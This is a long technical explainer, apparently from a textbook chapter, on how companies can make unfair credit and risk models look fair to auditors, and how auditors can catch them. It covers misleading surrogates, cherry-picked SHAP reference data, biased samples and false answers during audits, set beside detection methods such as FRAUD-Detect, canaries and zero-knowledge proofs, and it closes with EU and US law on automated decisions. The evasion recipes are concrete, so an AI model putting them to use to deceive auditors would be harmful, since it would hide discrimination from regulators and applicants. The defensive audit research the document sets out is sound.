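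Surrogates built without any fairness constraint had only slightly higher fidelity. The default credit result adds little evidence, since halving a gap of 0.03 requires changing fewer than 1% of the answers. The other three gaps were large enough to matter in an audit.

When the researchers tested the surrogates on another sixth of the data, fidelity and unfairness were much the same as before. Only a fraction lost enough fidelity to arouse suspicion. A misleading surrogate will therefore usually still look faithful when tested on a second group of applicants, and the company can go on using it to justify later decisions.

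Many surrogates could also be used to explain a different black box. On Adult, one logistic regression agreed with a neural network for 95% of people and with three other types of model for 93% to 95%. This is unsurprising if accurate models trained on the same data mostly give the same answers. It also means that a company can update its model and keep the old explanation without a visible drop in fidelity. However, some surrogates no longer met the fairness limit when the researchers tried them on another model.

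Aïvodji and colleagues suggest searching for the smallest and largest gaps among all surrogates of one type with, say, 95% fidelity. An auditor can do this search herself if she has applicants' records and the decisions they received. The range measures how much the company could change the gap by choosing a different surrogate. If the gaps run from 0 to 0.2, a company's surrogate with a gap of 0.05 is almost no evidence about the model. For logistic regressions that imitated a neural network, the range was wider on the Adult dataset than on COMPAS, so the Adult model was easier to fairwash.

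### Comparing the surrogate's errors across groups

In the example with 100 men and 100 women, the surrogate wrongly refused only men and wrongly accepted only women. In *Washing The Unwashable* (2022), Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues used this pattern of errors to build a test called FRAUD-Detect. The auditor needs applicants' records, their group membership and the decisions they received, and she must be able to run the surrogate. She doesn't need to query the black box.

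The auditor splits each group into the people the black box accepted and those it refused, then calculates how often the surrogate accepts people in each subset. The table compares two invented surrogates for the same bank. They have the same fidelity, but only the first makes errors at equal rates in both groups.

| | Even-handed surrogate | Fairwashed surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 90% | 90% |
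| Accepted men whom it also accepts | 54 of 60 (90%) | 51 of 60 (85%) |
| Refused men whom it accepts | 4 of 40 (10%) | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |
| Accepted women whom it also accepts | 36 of 40 (90%) | 39 of 40 (97.5%) |
| Refused women whom it accepts | 6 of 60 (10%) | 9 of 60 (15%) |
| Demographic parity gap (black box: 0.20) | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Divergence between the groups | 0 | 0.24 |

The last row sums up the difference between the groups as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For each group, FRAUD-Detect lists four rates: the two in the table and their complements, the shares that the surrogate refuses. If $C_{0,j}$ and $C_{1,j}$ are the rates for the two groups, the divergence is

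$$\sum_{j=1}^{4}C_{0,j}\,\ln\frac{C_{0,j}}{C_{1,j}}$$

The auditor suspects fairwashing if this exceeds a threshold. With only 100 people in each group, chance could easily produce differences like those in the table, so she would want a larger sample. Small groups also make it more likely that one group has no errors of a kind that occurs in the other, which can make the divergence infinite.

### Why an honest surrogate can also look too fair

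The even-handed surrogate in the table also understates the bank's gap, at 0.16 instead of 0.20. Shamsabadi and colleagues prove that this is no accident. Let $b_g$ be the share of group $g$ that the black box accepts, $T_g$ the share of those people whom the surrogate also accepts, and $F_g$ the share of refused people whom it accepts. The surrogate's acceptance rate for the group is then

$$b_gT_g+(1-b_g)F_g$$

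If $T$ and $F$ are the same in both groups, subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives

$$\Delta_S=\Delta_B(T-F)$$

For the even-handed surrogate, that is $0.2\times(0.9-0.1)=0.16$. The factor $T-F$ equals 1 only if the surrogate reproduces every decision, so any imperfect surrogate with equal error rates across groups makes an unfair black box look fairer. Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude that fairwashing is impossible to eliminate while the black box remains unfair. If the error rates differ between groups, the formula has extra terms that depend on the differences in $T$ and $F$, so their test measures those differences.

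The theorem is narrower than that conclusion suggests. It counts any understatement of the gap as fairwashing, whether or not the company intended it. Unequal errors can also cancel the understatement or make the surrogate look more unfair than the black box. The proof excludes these cases because a company has no reason to offer such a surrogate. A surrogate's smaller gap therefore doesn't prove dishonesty, and an auditor should never use it as an estimate of the model's own gap.

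The auditor can calculate the gap in the real decisions directly, since FRAUD-Detect already requires those decisions. But people who complain are not a random sample, and most of them will have been refused. FRAUD-Detect is less affected by this than the parity gap, because it compares people who received the same decision. It still requires some accepted applicants from each group, so a file of complaints from refused women would not be enough.

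### How well the test worked

Shamsabadi and colleagues tested FRAUD-Detect on COMPAS, Adult and the bank marketing data, using four types of black box, with logistic regressions and decision trees as surrogates. The divergence generally rose as they forced the surrogates to look fairer. For decision trees that imitated a random forest on COMPAS, halving the surrogate's gap quadrupled the divergence.

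The results varied greatly between datasets. On COMPAS, the average divergence for each pair of black box and surrogate ranged from 0.10 to 0.17 with mild fairwashing (5% on the researchers' scale) and from 0.16 to 0.26 with strong fairwashing (50%). On the bank marketing data, the range barely changed, from 0.03–0.05 to 0.03–0.06. An auditor using a threshold that works for one bank could therefore miss every fairwashed surrogate at another.

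The researchers also considered a company that knows about the test and searches for a surrogate that passes it. On COMPAS, one black box had a gap of 0.214. With a threshold of 0.2, the company could find a high-fidelity surrogate that had no gap and passed the test. With a threshold of 0.1, it could reduce the gap only to 0.107, hiding about half of the unfairness. But mildly fairwashed surrogates of the same type of black box had an average divergence of about 0.1, so a threshold this strict might also flag many honest surrogates. On Adult, the search did not find the best possible surrogate, so evading the test there may be easier than the results suggest.

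An auditor can set the threshold by training her own surrogates on the same records and decisions, without trying to make them fair. If she trains fifty decision trees with divergences between 0.02 and 0.08, and the company's tree has a divergence of 0.24, she has good reason to ask how the company chose it. If the company's divergence is within the range of her own trees, FRAUD-Detect won't flag the surrogate, but it may still mislead her about which features the model uses.

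### Hiding a feature behind its proxy

In the invented town, group $A$ and postcode $Z$ agree for 90% of people. If the black box accepts people with $A=1$, the surrogate "accept if $Z=1$" has a fidelity of 90% and doesn't use $A$. Its gap is 0.8, close to the black box's gap of 1, so it hides the black box's use of the sensitive feature but leaves most of the inequality visible. FRAUD-Detect can't assess this surrogate, because the black box accepts nobody with $A=0$, which leaves one of the rates undefined.

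A reader who trusts this surrogate would think that the bank uses postcodes and might consider that acceptable. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) studied explanations that have high fidelity to a black box but misrepresent its biases. In its user study, such explanations could mislead domain experts into trusting a problematic model. Subject expertise is therefore no substitute for testing the surrogate, and it adds little evidence if a panel of loan officers finds the rules sensible.

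The auditor can instead test the surrogate on people for whom the proxy and the sensitive feature disagree. In the town, these are the 10% with $A=1$ and $Z=0$ or the reverse. The surrogate matches the bank's decisions for all of them if the bank uses postcodes, but for none of them if the bank uses $A$, although overall fidelity is still 90% in that case. If there are several proxies, she can train a model to predict the sensitive feature from the permitted features, then test the surrogate on the people for whom that prediction is wrong.

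### Reference data without any variation

The company can also hide the sensitive feature through the records it supplies for SHAP. For the model that outputs $A$ and the person with $A=1$ and $Z=1$, marginal SHAP gave $A$ a score of 0.5 with the whole town as reference data. If everybody in the reference data has $A=1$, the average output is 1 before anything is known, and it stays at 1 whichever feature SHAP reveals first:

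$$\phi_A=\tfrac12(1-1)+\tfrac12(1-1)=0$$

The company can also choose a score in between. If a share $p$ of the reference records has $A=1$, the score is $1-p$, so a sample in which 90% of records have $A=1$ gives a score of 0.1.

An auditor who knows the overall acceptance rate will easily catch this crude version. The base value, which is the average output over the reference data, is also $p$, whereas the model's average output over the whole town is 0.5. A careful company will therefore pick records that don't change such averages.

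### Samples picked to pass statistical tests

Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara (2019), in *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling*, considered a company that publishes some of its decisions as evidence of fairness. The company could choose records in which equal shares of men and women were accepted, but the incomes or ages within each group might then look odd. Their method selects records that show only a small gap in acceptance rates and otherwise resemble the full data as closely as possible.

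In one loan example, incomes were spread evenly between 0 and 1. One group needed an income above 0.5 and the other only 0.3, so their acceptance rates were 50% and 70%. The company published 200 of its 1,000 decisions, chosen so that the gap between the groups' acceptance rates was below 0.1. The auditor had 200 independent records without decisions. She compared the incomes in the two samples using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest difference between two cumulative distributions. When the company aimed for an acceptance rate of 60% in both groups, the test flagged its sample about 5% of the time, the same rate at which it flags honest samples.

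The size of the samples explains much of this result. To lower the favoured group's acceptance rate from 70% to 60%, the company must raise the share of that group with incomes below 0.3 from 30% to 40%. With about 100 people on each side of the comparison, the test raises an alarm only if the difference is at least about 0.19, so it usually misses a difference of 0.1. With 1,000 on each side, the threshold falls to about 0.06, and the auditor would usually catch the company.

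Larger samples help less if the decisions are partly random, because the company can then publish people from one group who got favorable decisions by chance and people from the other who got unfavorable ones by chance, without distorting the distribution of incomes in either group. Fukuchi and colleagues warn that this randomness lets a company cheat far more effectively.

Records with many features are also difficult to compare. On the Adult dataset, the auditor had 18,842 independent records to check against 2,000 published ones. Fukuchi and colleagues measured how far the published records would have to move to match the independent ones. They chose this measure after ruling out the usual tests that compare many features at once, which were too weak. Even so, the biased samples could look much like honest random samples. A different test might have done better, so the result doesn't prove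 that such samples are undetectable.

### Samples that lower a SHAP score

*Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to reference data. In its scenario, the company gives the auditor the model's output for every person in each group, and she finds a parity gap. The company replies that acceptable features explain the gap. To check, the auditor uses SHAP to compare people in the disadvantaged group with people in the other group. This gives each feature a score, and the scores add up to the gap. Citing privacy, the company hands over only 200 records from each group. It picks the disadvantaged group's records at random but chooses the other group's records to make the sensitive feature's score small.

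Across 46 trials on four datasets, the selection typically reduced the score by about 90% on COMPAS and bank marketing, and by about 50% on Adult and on Communities and Crime, where the largest reduction on each was also 90%. In one Adult example, gender fell from the most negative score to sixth place. The auditor used two statistical tests to compare the outputs of the supplied records with the full list of outputs, and consistently failed to detect the selection.

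These tests fail because people with the same output can have different effects on the SHAP scores. Suppose the bank gives men 20 extra points only in postcode 1. A man there who earns €40,000 gets 60 points, as does a man in postcode 0 who earns €60,000. For a woman in postcode 1, the SHAP score for sex is −20 when she is compared with the first man and −10 when she is compared with the second. Replacing men like the first with men like the second therefore halves her score for sex and leaves the outputs unchanged. An auditor who compared postcodes or incomes instead of outputs would notice the change.

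The method works only on models in which the effect of the sensitive feature varies between people. If the bank gave every man the same 20 extra points, the selection would achieve nothing, because each comparison between a woman and a man would give sex a score of −20. The method also targets marginal SHAP, and Laberge and colleagues left conditional SHAP to future work.

In preliminary trials on the Adult dataset, attempts to hide gender, relationship and marital status together considerably lowered two of the three scores, while the third stayed about the same or became slightly more negative. An auditor should therefore check the scores of close proxies as well as the sensitive feature's.

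### Drawing the sample and reporting the range

The surest remedy is for the auditor to draw the sample herself. In Laberge and colleagues' scenario, the company could number everyone on the list of outputs and the auditor could choose 200 numbers from each group at random, so the company would reveal no more records than before. She can then check that each record produces the output on the list, which makes it harder for the company to substitute another person's file. She should also compare the length of the list with an independent figure, such as the number of applications the bank reported that year, in case the company left people out.

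She can then repeat the draw and report how much the score varies. For the woman with €40,000 at the bank that gives every man 20 extra points, the score for sex is −20 times the share of men in the reference data. If half of all applicants are men, about 95% of random samples of 100 give a score between −12 and −8. A company's sample that gives −3 is therefore almost certainly not random. Laberge and colleagues also tested what happens when a company redraws random samples and keeps the best one, and this lowered the scores much less than their own method did in the same time. Redrawing from the company's 200 records would not help the auditor, because every new sample would have the same bias as those records.

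The auditor should report deliberate changes of the reference group separately from random variation. For example, the women-only reference data change the same woman's score for sex from −10 to 0. If the company proposes these data, the auditor can accept the calculation and still report, next to that score, the one calculated with all applicants as the reference group.

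## Testing the model's decisions directly and verifying its answers

An auditor who can query the model doesn't need a surrogate or an attribution to find out how it treats men and women. She can change the sensitive feature in real records, compare the model's decisions for similar people from different groups, or compare the groups' acceptance rates. All three tests assume that the provider answers her queries with the model it uses for its customers, but a dishonest provider may use a different one.

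### Changing only the sensitive feature

If a decision reverses when only the recorded sex changes, this proves that the model uses sex directly. How often the auditor can see the effect of sex depends partly on whether the provider reveals scores or only decisions. The invented bank gives men 20 extra points, so the two scores in every pair differ. If the bank reveals only decisions, she will see a difference only for applicants who earn at least €30,000 but less than €50,000, because they pass only with the extra points. She should therefore ask for scores or include many applicants close to the pass mark.

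Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, ran a similar test on 30 small neural networks trained on the German credit data. They gave each of 50 applicants the sensitive values of the other 49 in turn. Replacing only the field for sex and marital status reversed 0.27% of decisions on average, and replacing only foreign-worker status reversed 2.27%. Replacing those two fields, age and employment all at once reversed 4.25%. Nobody had built these networks to discriminate, so the low rates mainly reflect how little the networks relied on the four fields.

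If a share $p$ of pairs reverse, the auditor needs about $\ln 0.01/\ln(1-p)$ pairs for a 99% chance of finding at least one reversal. That is 107 pairs at a rate of 4.25% and about 1,700 at 0.27%. Le Merrer and Trédan give 160 and 2,555, more than their average rates imply. When they put a random value into one of the four fields, 8.09% of decisions reversed. However, a provider may recognise such profiles as artificial, and a scaffolded model could apply its harmless rule to them.

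Changing only the sensitive features doesn't reveal whether a model uses proxies for them. Le Merrer and Trédan call a model legitimate if changing the sensitive features never changes its decision, so a bank's model that decides loans by postcode in a segregated town counts as legitimate. The auditor can also change the postcode, but if the decision changes, that shows only that the model uses postcodes.

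### Comparing matched people

The auditor can compare the model's decisions on real people from different groups who have similar permitted features, instead of editing records. A scaffolded model then has no artificial records to detect. The result depends on which features she uses to match people.

Suppose the invented town has 1,000 people, with 500 in each group, and group $A$ and postcode $Z$ agree for 90% of them. Each postcode then contains 450 people from one group and 50 from the other, so matching on postcode gives at most 100 pairs. All 100 pairs get different decisions if the bank lends by group, but none do if it lends by postcode, so an auditor who stops there will miss the proxy. She would see the large gap between the groups if she didn't match on postcode, so it helps to run the comparison with and without each suspected proxy. A difference that disappears when she adds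 postcode to the matching suggests that the model uses postcode or something closely related to it.

Matched people may still differ in a field the auditor left out. Different decisions for them are therefore weaker evidence that the model uses an attribute directly than a decision that reverses when only that attribute is edited. Exact matches also become rare as the number of fields grows, and looser matching allows other differences that could explain the decisions.

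### Comparing group rates

Acceptance rates don't show what causes a gap, and they can hide opposite biases that cancel out. Sample size also limits what the auditor can conclude. If a bank accepts 300 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women, the gap is 0.20, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.06. The auditor can conclude that the gap exceeds 0.05, but could not reliably distinguish a gap of 0.05 from none with samples of this size. Some auditors instead divide the lower acceptance rate by the higher one. Under the "80 percent rule" that the American Equal Employment Opportunity Commission promotes, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. The bank's ratio is 0.67.

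Le Merrer and Trédan relate this ratio to the test that edits one field. If the groups have the same permitted features, and being recorded as a man never hurts an applicant, the share of decisions that reverse equals the gap in acceptance rates. With rates of 60% and 40%, 20% of the pairs reverse, and testing 21 pairs gives the auditor a 99% chance of finding a reversal. Rates of 3% and 2% have the same ratio, but only 1% of the pairs reverse, so the auditor needs 459 pairs for the same chance.

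In real data the groups usually differ, and combining the two tests helps to locate the source of a gap. Suppose the gap in acceptance rates is 0.20, and changing the recorded sex from female to male turns a refusal into an acceptance for 5% of women and never does the opposite. Recording every woman as male would then reduce the gap to 0.15, and this remaining gap must come from proxies or from legitimate differences such as income.

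### Why one explanation cannot be checked

Le Merrer and Trédan take their title from a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but tells them the problem is their shoes. A remote provider can likewise make a discriminatory decision, then find a rule that ignores the sensitive features but gives this applicant the same answer, and present that rule as the explanation. Such a rule always exists because every yes-or-no rule has an opposite, so exactly half of the rules that ignore the sensitive features agree with any one decision.

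The applicant can check that the explanation describes her file correctly and fits the bank's decision, but not whether the bank would apply the same reason to anyone else. A single explanation therefore can't rule out discrimination.

An auditor can expose a false explanation by comparing several of the model's decisions. Le Merrer and Trédan look for two people with the same permitted features and different decisions, and prove that such a pair exists if and only if the model uses a sensitive feature directly. If the explanation is a general rule, the two people need to match only on the features in the rule. For example, a woman who is told that the bank refuses everyone in a temporary job can disprove this by finding one accepted applicant in a temporary job. A list of SHAP scores contains no such rule, so a pair with the same permitted features and different decisions would show that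 the model uses sex, but not that the scores were miscalculated.

Failing to find a pair proves little unless the auditor has tried every combination of features, which is impossible for most models. The provider can also limit the number of queries or block a customer who sends too many, and customers may not know every feature the provider uses. Le Merrer and Trédan suggest that users pool their observations, as researchers did when they used 43 Uber accounts to study surge pricing.

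### How few answers a provider has to change

These tests fail if the provider gives the auditor false answers. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite a Reuters report that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, then ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements the regulators would have found.

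Passing a parity test takes few false answers. Take the bank that accepts 300 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women, and suppose the auditor allows a gap of up to 0.05. If the bank falsely reports 75 of the refused women as accepted, the women's rate rises to 275 in 500, or 55%, and the bank passes without changing a single real decision. Godinot and colleagues prove that no smaller number would do. One changed answer moves the gap by at most $1/n_{\min}$, where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smaller group, so a provider with a true gap $d$ and a limit $\varepsilon$ has to change at least

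$$\bigl\lceil(|d|-\varepsilon)\,n_{\min}\bigr\rceil=(0.20-0.05)\times500=75$$

answers. If the same 1,000 records came from 900 men and 100 women, 15 would be enough. An auditor who can choose her records should therefore include equal numbers from each group.

She can also plant records for which she already knows the real decision, for example because she submitted them earlier as an ordinary customer. Godinot and colleagues call these canaries. If the bank changes $m$ of $n$ answers, and each of $k$ canaries has a probability $q$ of going unrecognised, the chance of catching a false answer is

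$$1-\Bigl(1-\frac{qm}{n}\Bigr)^k$$

With 75 changes among 1,000 answers and ten canaries that the bank never recognises, that is 54%.

The formula assumes that the bank is equally likely to change any answer, but only accepting refused women or refusing accepted men narrows the gap. There are 300 refused women and 300 accepted men. If the auditor uses five canaries in each group and the bank changes the answers for 75 refused women, her chance of catching it is $1-0.75^5$, or 76%. The chance is about the same if the bank divides the changes between the two groups.

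### Hiding which answers the auditor will use

The bank can minimize its changes because it knows which records the auditor will count. Godinot and colleagues propose an oblivious audit, which hides the choice of records from the provider. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of candidate records, and the provider commits to its answers for all of them. The auditor then draws a random sample and collects those answers by private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique for looking up an entry in a database without revealing which one. She encrypts the entry's position, the provider combines the encrypted request with the whole database, and only she can decrypt the result. The version Godinot and colleagues use also lets her verify that the provider has not changed its answers since committing to them.

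Retrieval took about a millisecond from a 128 KiB database, which can hold a million yes-or-no answers, and less than four seconds from an 8 GiB one. The provider's main extra work is running its model on all the candidates.

Suppose the candidate set has 5,000 people from each group, again with a gap of 0.20, and the auditor draws 500 from each. To reduce the gap in the candidate set to 0.05, the bank must change 750 answers instead of 75. Even then it passes only about half the time, because the gap in a random sample is as likely to be above 0.05 as below it. If the bank changes 1,000 answers and eliminates the gap, it passes about nine times in ten.

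Godinot and colleagues give a formula for the number of changes that lets a provider pass with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\left(|d|-\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{n_{\min}}}\right)N_{\min}$$

Here $N_{\min}$ is the size of the smaller group among the candidates and $n_{\min}$ is its size in the sample. The paper presents the result as the number of changes a provider is forced to make, but its proof shows only that this many changes are enough, so fewer might also work. The formula can also give impossible results. In the example, it gives 1,412 changes for a 95% chance of passing, a number that would require a gap smaller than zero.

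The chance of catching the bank also rises proportionally less than the number of changes, because it depends on the share of answers that are false. The bank now has to change 10% of its answers instead of 7.5%, so the chance that ten randomly chosen canaries catch it rises only from 54% to 65%.

Godinot and colleagues applied their formulas to seven combinations of dataset and sensitive feature, using credit card default, COMPAS and hate speech data. In each case, the provider wanted to hide half of its gap. The number of changes roughly quadrupled, because the candidate set was twice as large as the audit sample and the provider removed its whole gap instead of half. For race in COMPAS, the number of changes rose from 39 to 156, and the calculated chance of detection with 50 canaries rose from 68% to 90%. For language in the hate speech data, where the smaller group made up 8% of the records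 and the gap was only 0.008, the chance of detection rose from 1.5% to 2.8%. These detection rates come from the formulas, so they don't show how a real provider would respond.

Without the canaries, a provider can pass the audit by giving fair answers for the entire candidate set, while treating its customers as before. The candidates must also resemble the provider's customers, or the result will not apply to those customers. Godinot and colleagues suggest that the auditor could make manipulation harder by asking for the smaller group's answers first. The provider would then have to make any later changes in the larger group, where each change moves the gap between the groups less. They also consider letting the auditor run encrypted queries on the model, which would remove the need for a shared list of candidates, but they judge that this would take too many resources for now.

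### Checking answers against known outcomes

An auditor who doesn't know the provider's real decisions may still know the correct answers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies an auditor who has her own labelled records, such as census records that state whether each person has a job. She compares the provider's answers with these labels. A provider that changes answers to look fair will usually make more mistakes, so she suspects manipulation if the error rate is higher than she would expect from a competent model.

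The auditor must keep her labels private, because Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a provider who knows exactly which answers she would consider plausible can always choose a set that is both plausible and fair. With private labels, her chance of detecting manipulation depends on how unequal the true outcomes are, compared with how many errors she tolerates. If the true outcomes already satisfy parity, their analysis gives her no chance of detection, since the provider can move its answers towards parity without moving them away from the truth. If reaching parity would require as many errors as she tolerates, she detects every manipulation. These results assume that the provider's real model always falls within her tolerance, so that she never accuses an honest provider.

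Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested the method with employment records from Minnesota and photographs of celebrities, on samples of 100 to 5,000 records. They set the tolerated error rate to that of the most accurate model they had trained. When models predicted whether a celebrity was smiling, the unfairness a provider could hide shrank towards zero as the sample grew. In the other three cases they present, a provider could still hide some unfairness even in large samples. Predicting smiles was the easier task, so accurate models differed little from one another and the auditor could set a strict limit.

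When a task is hard, the provider can give false answers without raising the model's error rate. Suppose the bank's model has an error rate of 15%, and the bank picks its 75 false answers from borderline applicants, about whom the model is right only half the time. The changes then correct about as many errors as they introduce, and the error rate stays at 15%. In lending, nobody also learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so the auditor may have no true labels for the people who matter most. Canaries avoid both problems because the auditor compares them with the bank's actual decisions.

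### Proving that an answer came from a committed model

Cryptography can prevent false answers instead of catching them. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties it to one model without revealing the model's parameters. It then supplies a zero-knowledge proof with each answer, which lets the auditor verify that the committed model produced the answer without learning anything else about the model. The bank could no longer change 75 answers, because it could not produce valid proofs for the changed ones.

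*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) extends this to LIME explanations. The bank commits to its model and to a secret random number, and the LIME settings are either public or part of the commitment. The customer then sends her application with her own random number. The two numbers determine the altered copies of her application, so the bank can't try many random numbers and keep the most convenient explanation. The proof covers how the copies are drawn, the model's answers to them and their weights. It also includes a quick check that the linear model's fit is close to the best possible one, so the customer's software doesn't have to repeat the fit.

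When the neural networks had two layers of 16 units and each explanation used 300 altered copies, generating a proof took at most 1.5 minutes and checking it took about 0.12 seconds. The proof system works with rounded numbers, which lowered the networks' accuracy by about one percentage point. Commercial models can be far larger, and generating a proof for every refused applicant could take a lot of computation.

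Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) present ZkAudit in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*. The provider commits to its training data and its model, and proves that training on those data produced the model. An auditor can then request any calculation on the data and model, such as a count of the decisions that reverse when one field changes, and receive the result with a proof. An audit cost as little as $10 for a simple recommender system and $108 for an image classifier. For comparison, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that training an eight-layer network by secure joint computation, in which several parties calculate together without sharing their data, could cost $450,000 in data transfer alone.

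Proving that training took place takes much longer for larger models. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, cite a system that needs about 15 minutes per training step for one image network, so a thousand steps would take more than ten days. They therefore prove only how a finished language model performs. The provider commits to the model before the auditor chooses the test texts, then proves the model's score on them. That score could be a difference between two groups of texts. Proofs took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times cover the main operations, measured separately, so a complete proof could take longer.

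A proof can be valid even when the explanation method is poor. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't stop a provider from training a model to give harmless explanations and biased predictions. If the committed model is scaffolded, the proof shows only that the bank ran LIME correctly on it. A proof could also confirm that sex has a SHAP score of zero for the woman with €40,000 when the reference data contain only women. Yadav and colleagues suggest proofs of training as a remedy, but ZkAudit does not protect against manipulated training data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes Confidential-PROFITT, a system that proves a provider trained a decision tree under fairness constraints. The auditor would still need to know whether the training data resembled the bank's applicants.

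The provider could also commit to one model for the audit and use another for its customers. To prevent this, each customer's decision would need a proof tied to the same commitment, and somebody would have to check those proofs.

### What each kind of access exposes

An auditor with query access has to trust the provider's answers unless she has canaries or proofs to check them with. If she gets the model, she can run it on her own computer, where the provider can't see her queries or alter the results. Training data and decision logs let her check whether that model is the one the provider used. The table compares what each kind of access adds.

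| Manipulation | Queries only | Model file and code | Training data and logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a convenient explanation | She can rerun LIME and SHAP and measure the range of results | She can also run gradient methods and repeat the provider's exact procedure | Logs may reveal discarded runs, if the provider recorded them |
| Scaffolded model | She can compare behaviour on real and artificial records, if she has real ones | The code may contain a visible switch between two rules | Real records help her to create realistic test records |
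| Network altered to give the sensitive feature low attributions | Changing the feature can reveal its effect | Gradients alone may mislead her | She can retrain without the feature and compare accuracy |
| Misleading surrogate or sample | She can test the surrogate on her own records | She can do the same without trusting the provider's answers | She can compare the sample with the full list of decisions |
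| False answers during the audit | She needs canaries, private labels or proofs | She produces the answers herself | She can compare the answers with logged decisions |
| Different model for customers | She can send the same queries as an ordinary customer | The file alone doesn't reveal this | She can rerun logged applications and look for different decisions |

The last two columns are most useful together. If another model made 1% of last year's decisions and its answer differed from the submitted model's each time, rerunning 300 randomly chosen applications through the submitted file would have a 95% chance of exposing at least one mismatch. Logs can be false too, so she should compare some of them with the letters that applicants received. Whether she can demand the file or the logs depends on the law.

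## What the law lets an auditor demand, and what real audits show

European and American law both require companies to give people reasons for certain automated decisions, but the main rules don't say which explanation method to use. A bank that refuses a loan can usually choose the method itself, and it owes the reasons to the applicant, not to an outside auditor. An auditor generally needs the backing of a regulator or a court, or the company's consent, to get the model or the decision logs.

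### A refused phone contract

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Where such a decision is allowed, the person can usually contest it, and Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2022, Bordt and colleagues concluded that the GDPR gave people no general right to an explanation. The regulation mentions "an explanation" only in a recital, an introductory passage without the binding force of the articles. Bordt and colleagues expected the EU's highest court would have to settle what companies had to provide.

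The leading judgment is now the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the assessment. The agency replied that it had told her enough and that the rest was a trade secret.

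In October 2019, an Austrian court ruled that the agency had broken the law. The agency had explained CK's score by telling her that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the court found this explanation insufficient. The agency provided nothing more, and the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling accepted that. CK went to court again, and the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what Article 15 required.

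The Court answered that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. It must let her understand which of her personal data the company used. The Court added that a national court could accept a statement of how much the result would have changed with different data, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

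The words "actually applied" rule out an explanation that misdescribes the model, such as a surrogate that attributes a rejection to low income when income has no effect. It is less clear whether they rule out an explanation that is true but selective. Bob told Alice that more income and two more years of work would have got her the loan, which seems to fit the Court's example. But if the ruling also requires that Alice be able to understand which of her data the model used, it forbids Bob from leaving out her gender. Alice would still have to discover the omission.

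The ruling doesn't specify how a company should measure each feature's influence. A bank that admits to using applicants' sex as a feature could still choose reference data that make the feature's effect look small.

### Trade secrets and the court's expert

Under the ruling, a company that claims a trade secret must still give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to material containing other people's personal data. Austrian law had generally denied access that would compromise a business secret, but the Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion.

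This procedure matters to auditors because checking an explanation takes more information than understanding it. The Vienna court had appointed an expert, who listed what the agency should disclose as a minimum:

- the personal data behind each factor, with date of birth, address and sex as examples
- the formula for the score
- the value CK received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

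The expert also wanted a list of scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after it scored CK, so she could verify the rest.

Testing the claim of equal weighting requires other people's scores. Suppose an agency averages four factors, each scored from 0 to 100. If it weights them equally, two people who differ by 20 points on one factor and match on the others should have scores 5 points apart. If their scores are 12 points apart, the claim is false. CK could not have found this out from her own file, however clearly the agency explained it.

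The Court of Justice neither adopted nor rejected the expert's list as a whole. It held that a formula alone is a poor explanation for a customer. An expert who checks the decision does need the formula. The GDPR also lets data protection authorities obtain all the information they need for their tasks. An auditor who works for an authority or a court is therefore in a much stronger position than one who helps an applicant privately. The procedure can still be slow. More than five years passed between the Austrian decision in CK's favour and the Court's ruling, and the Vienna court then had to apply that ruling.

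### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including some used in education and employment. Bordt and colleagues analysed the draft Act, whose Article 13 required these systems to be transparent enough for "users" to interpret their output. By "users" the draft meant the organisations that deploy a system, so an employer could expect information from the developer of its hiring software, but a rejected candidate could not. The draft did not prescribe an explanation method or define interpretability in technical terms. It also required technical documentation and logs, which could help an auditor more than an explanation would.

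Article 86 of the final Act, adopted in 2024, gives a person affected by certain decisions based on high-risk systems the right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't specify an explanation method either.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) rules implementing it, require American lenders to tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal, or that they have a right to receive them. The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, says the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. A lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant would not see how it relates to repaying a loan.

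The notice can still be brief, because the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough. The rules don't set a number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help. Trade secrets are less of an obstacle than in Europe because the lender names only a few factors and keeps its weights and formula secret. A counterfactual, however, can reveal a threshold, as when a bank in an example from Martens and colleagues tells an applicant that she would have got the loan with an income above \$3,000.

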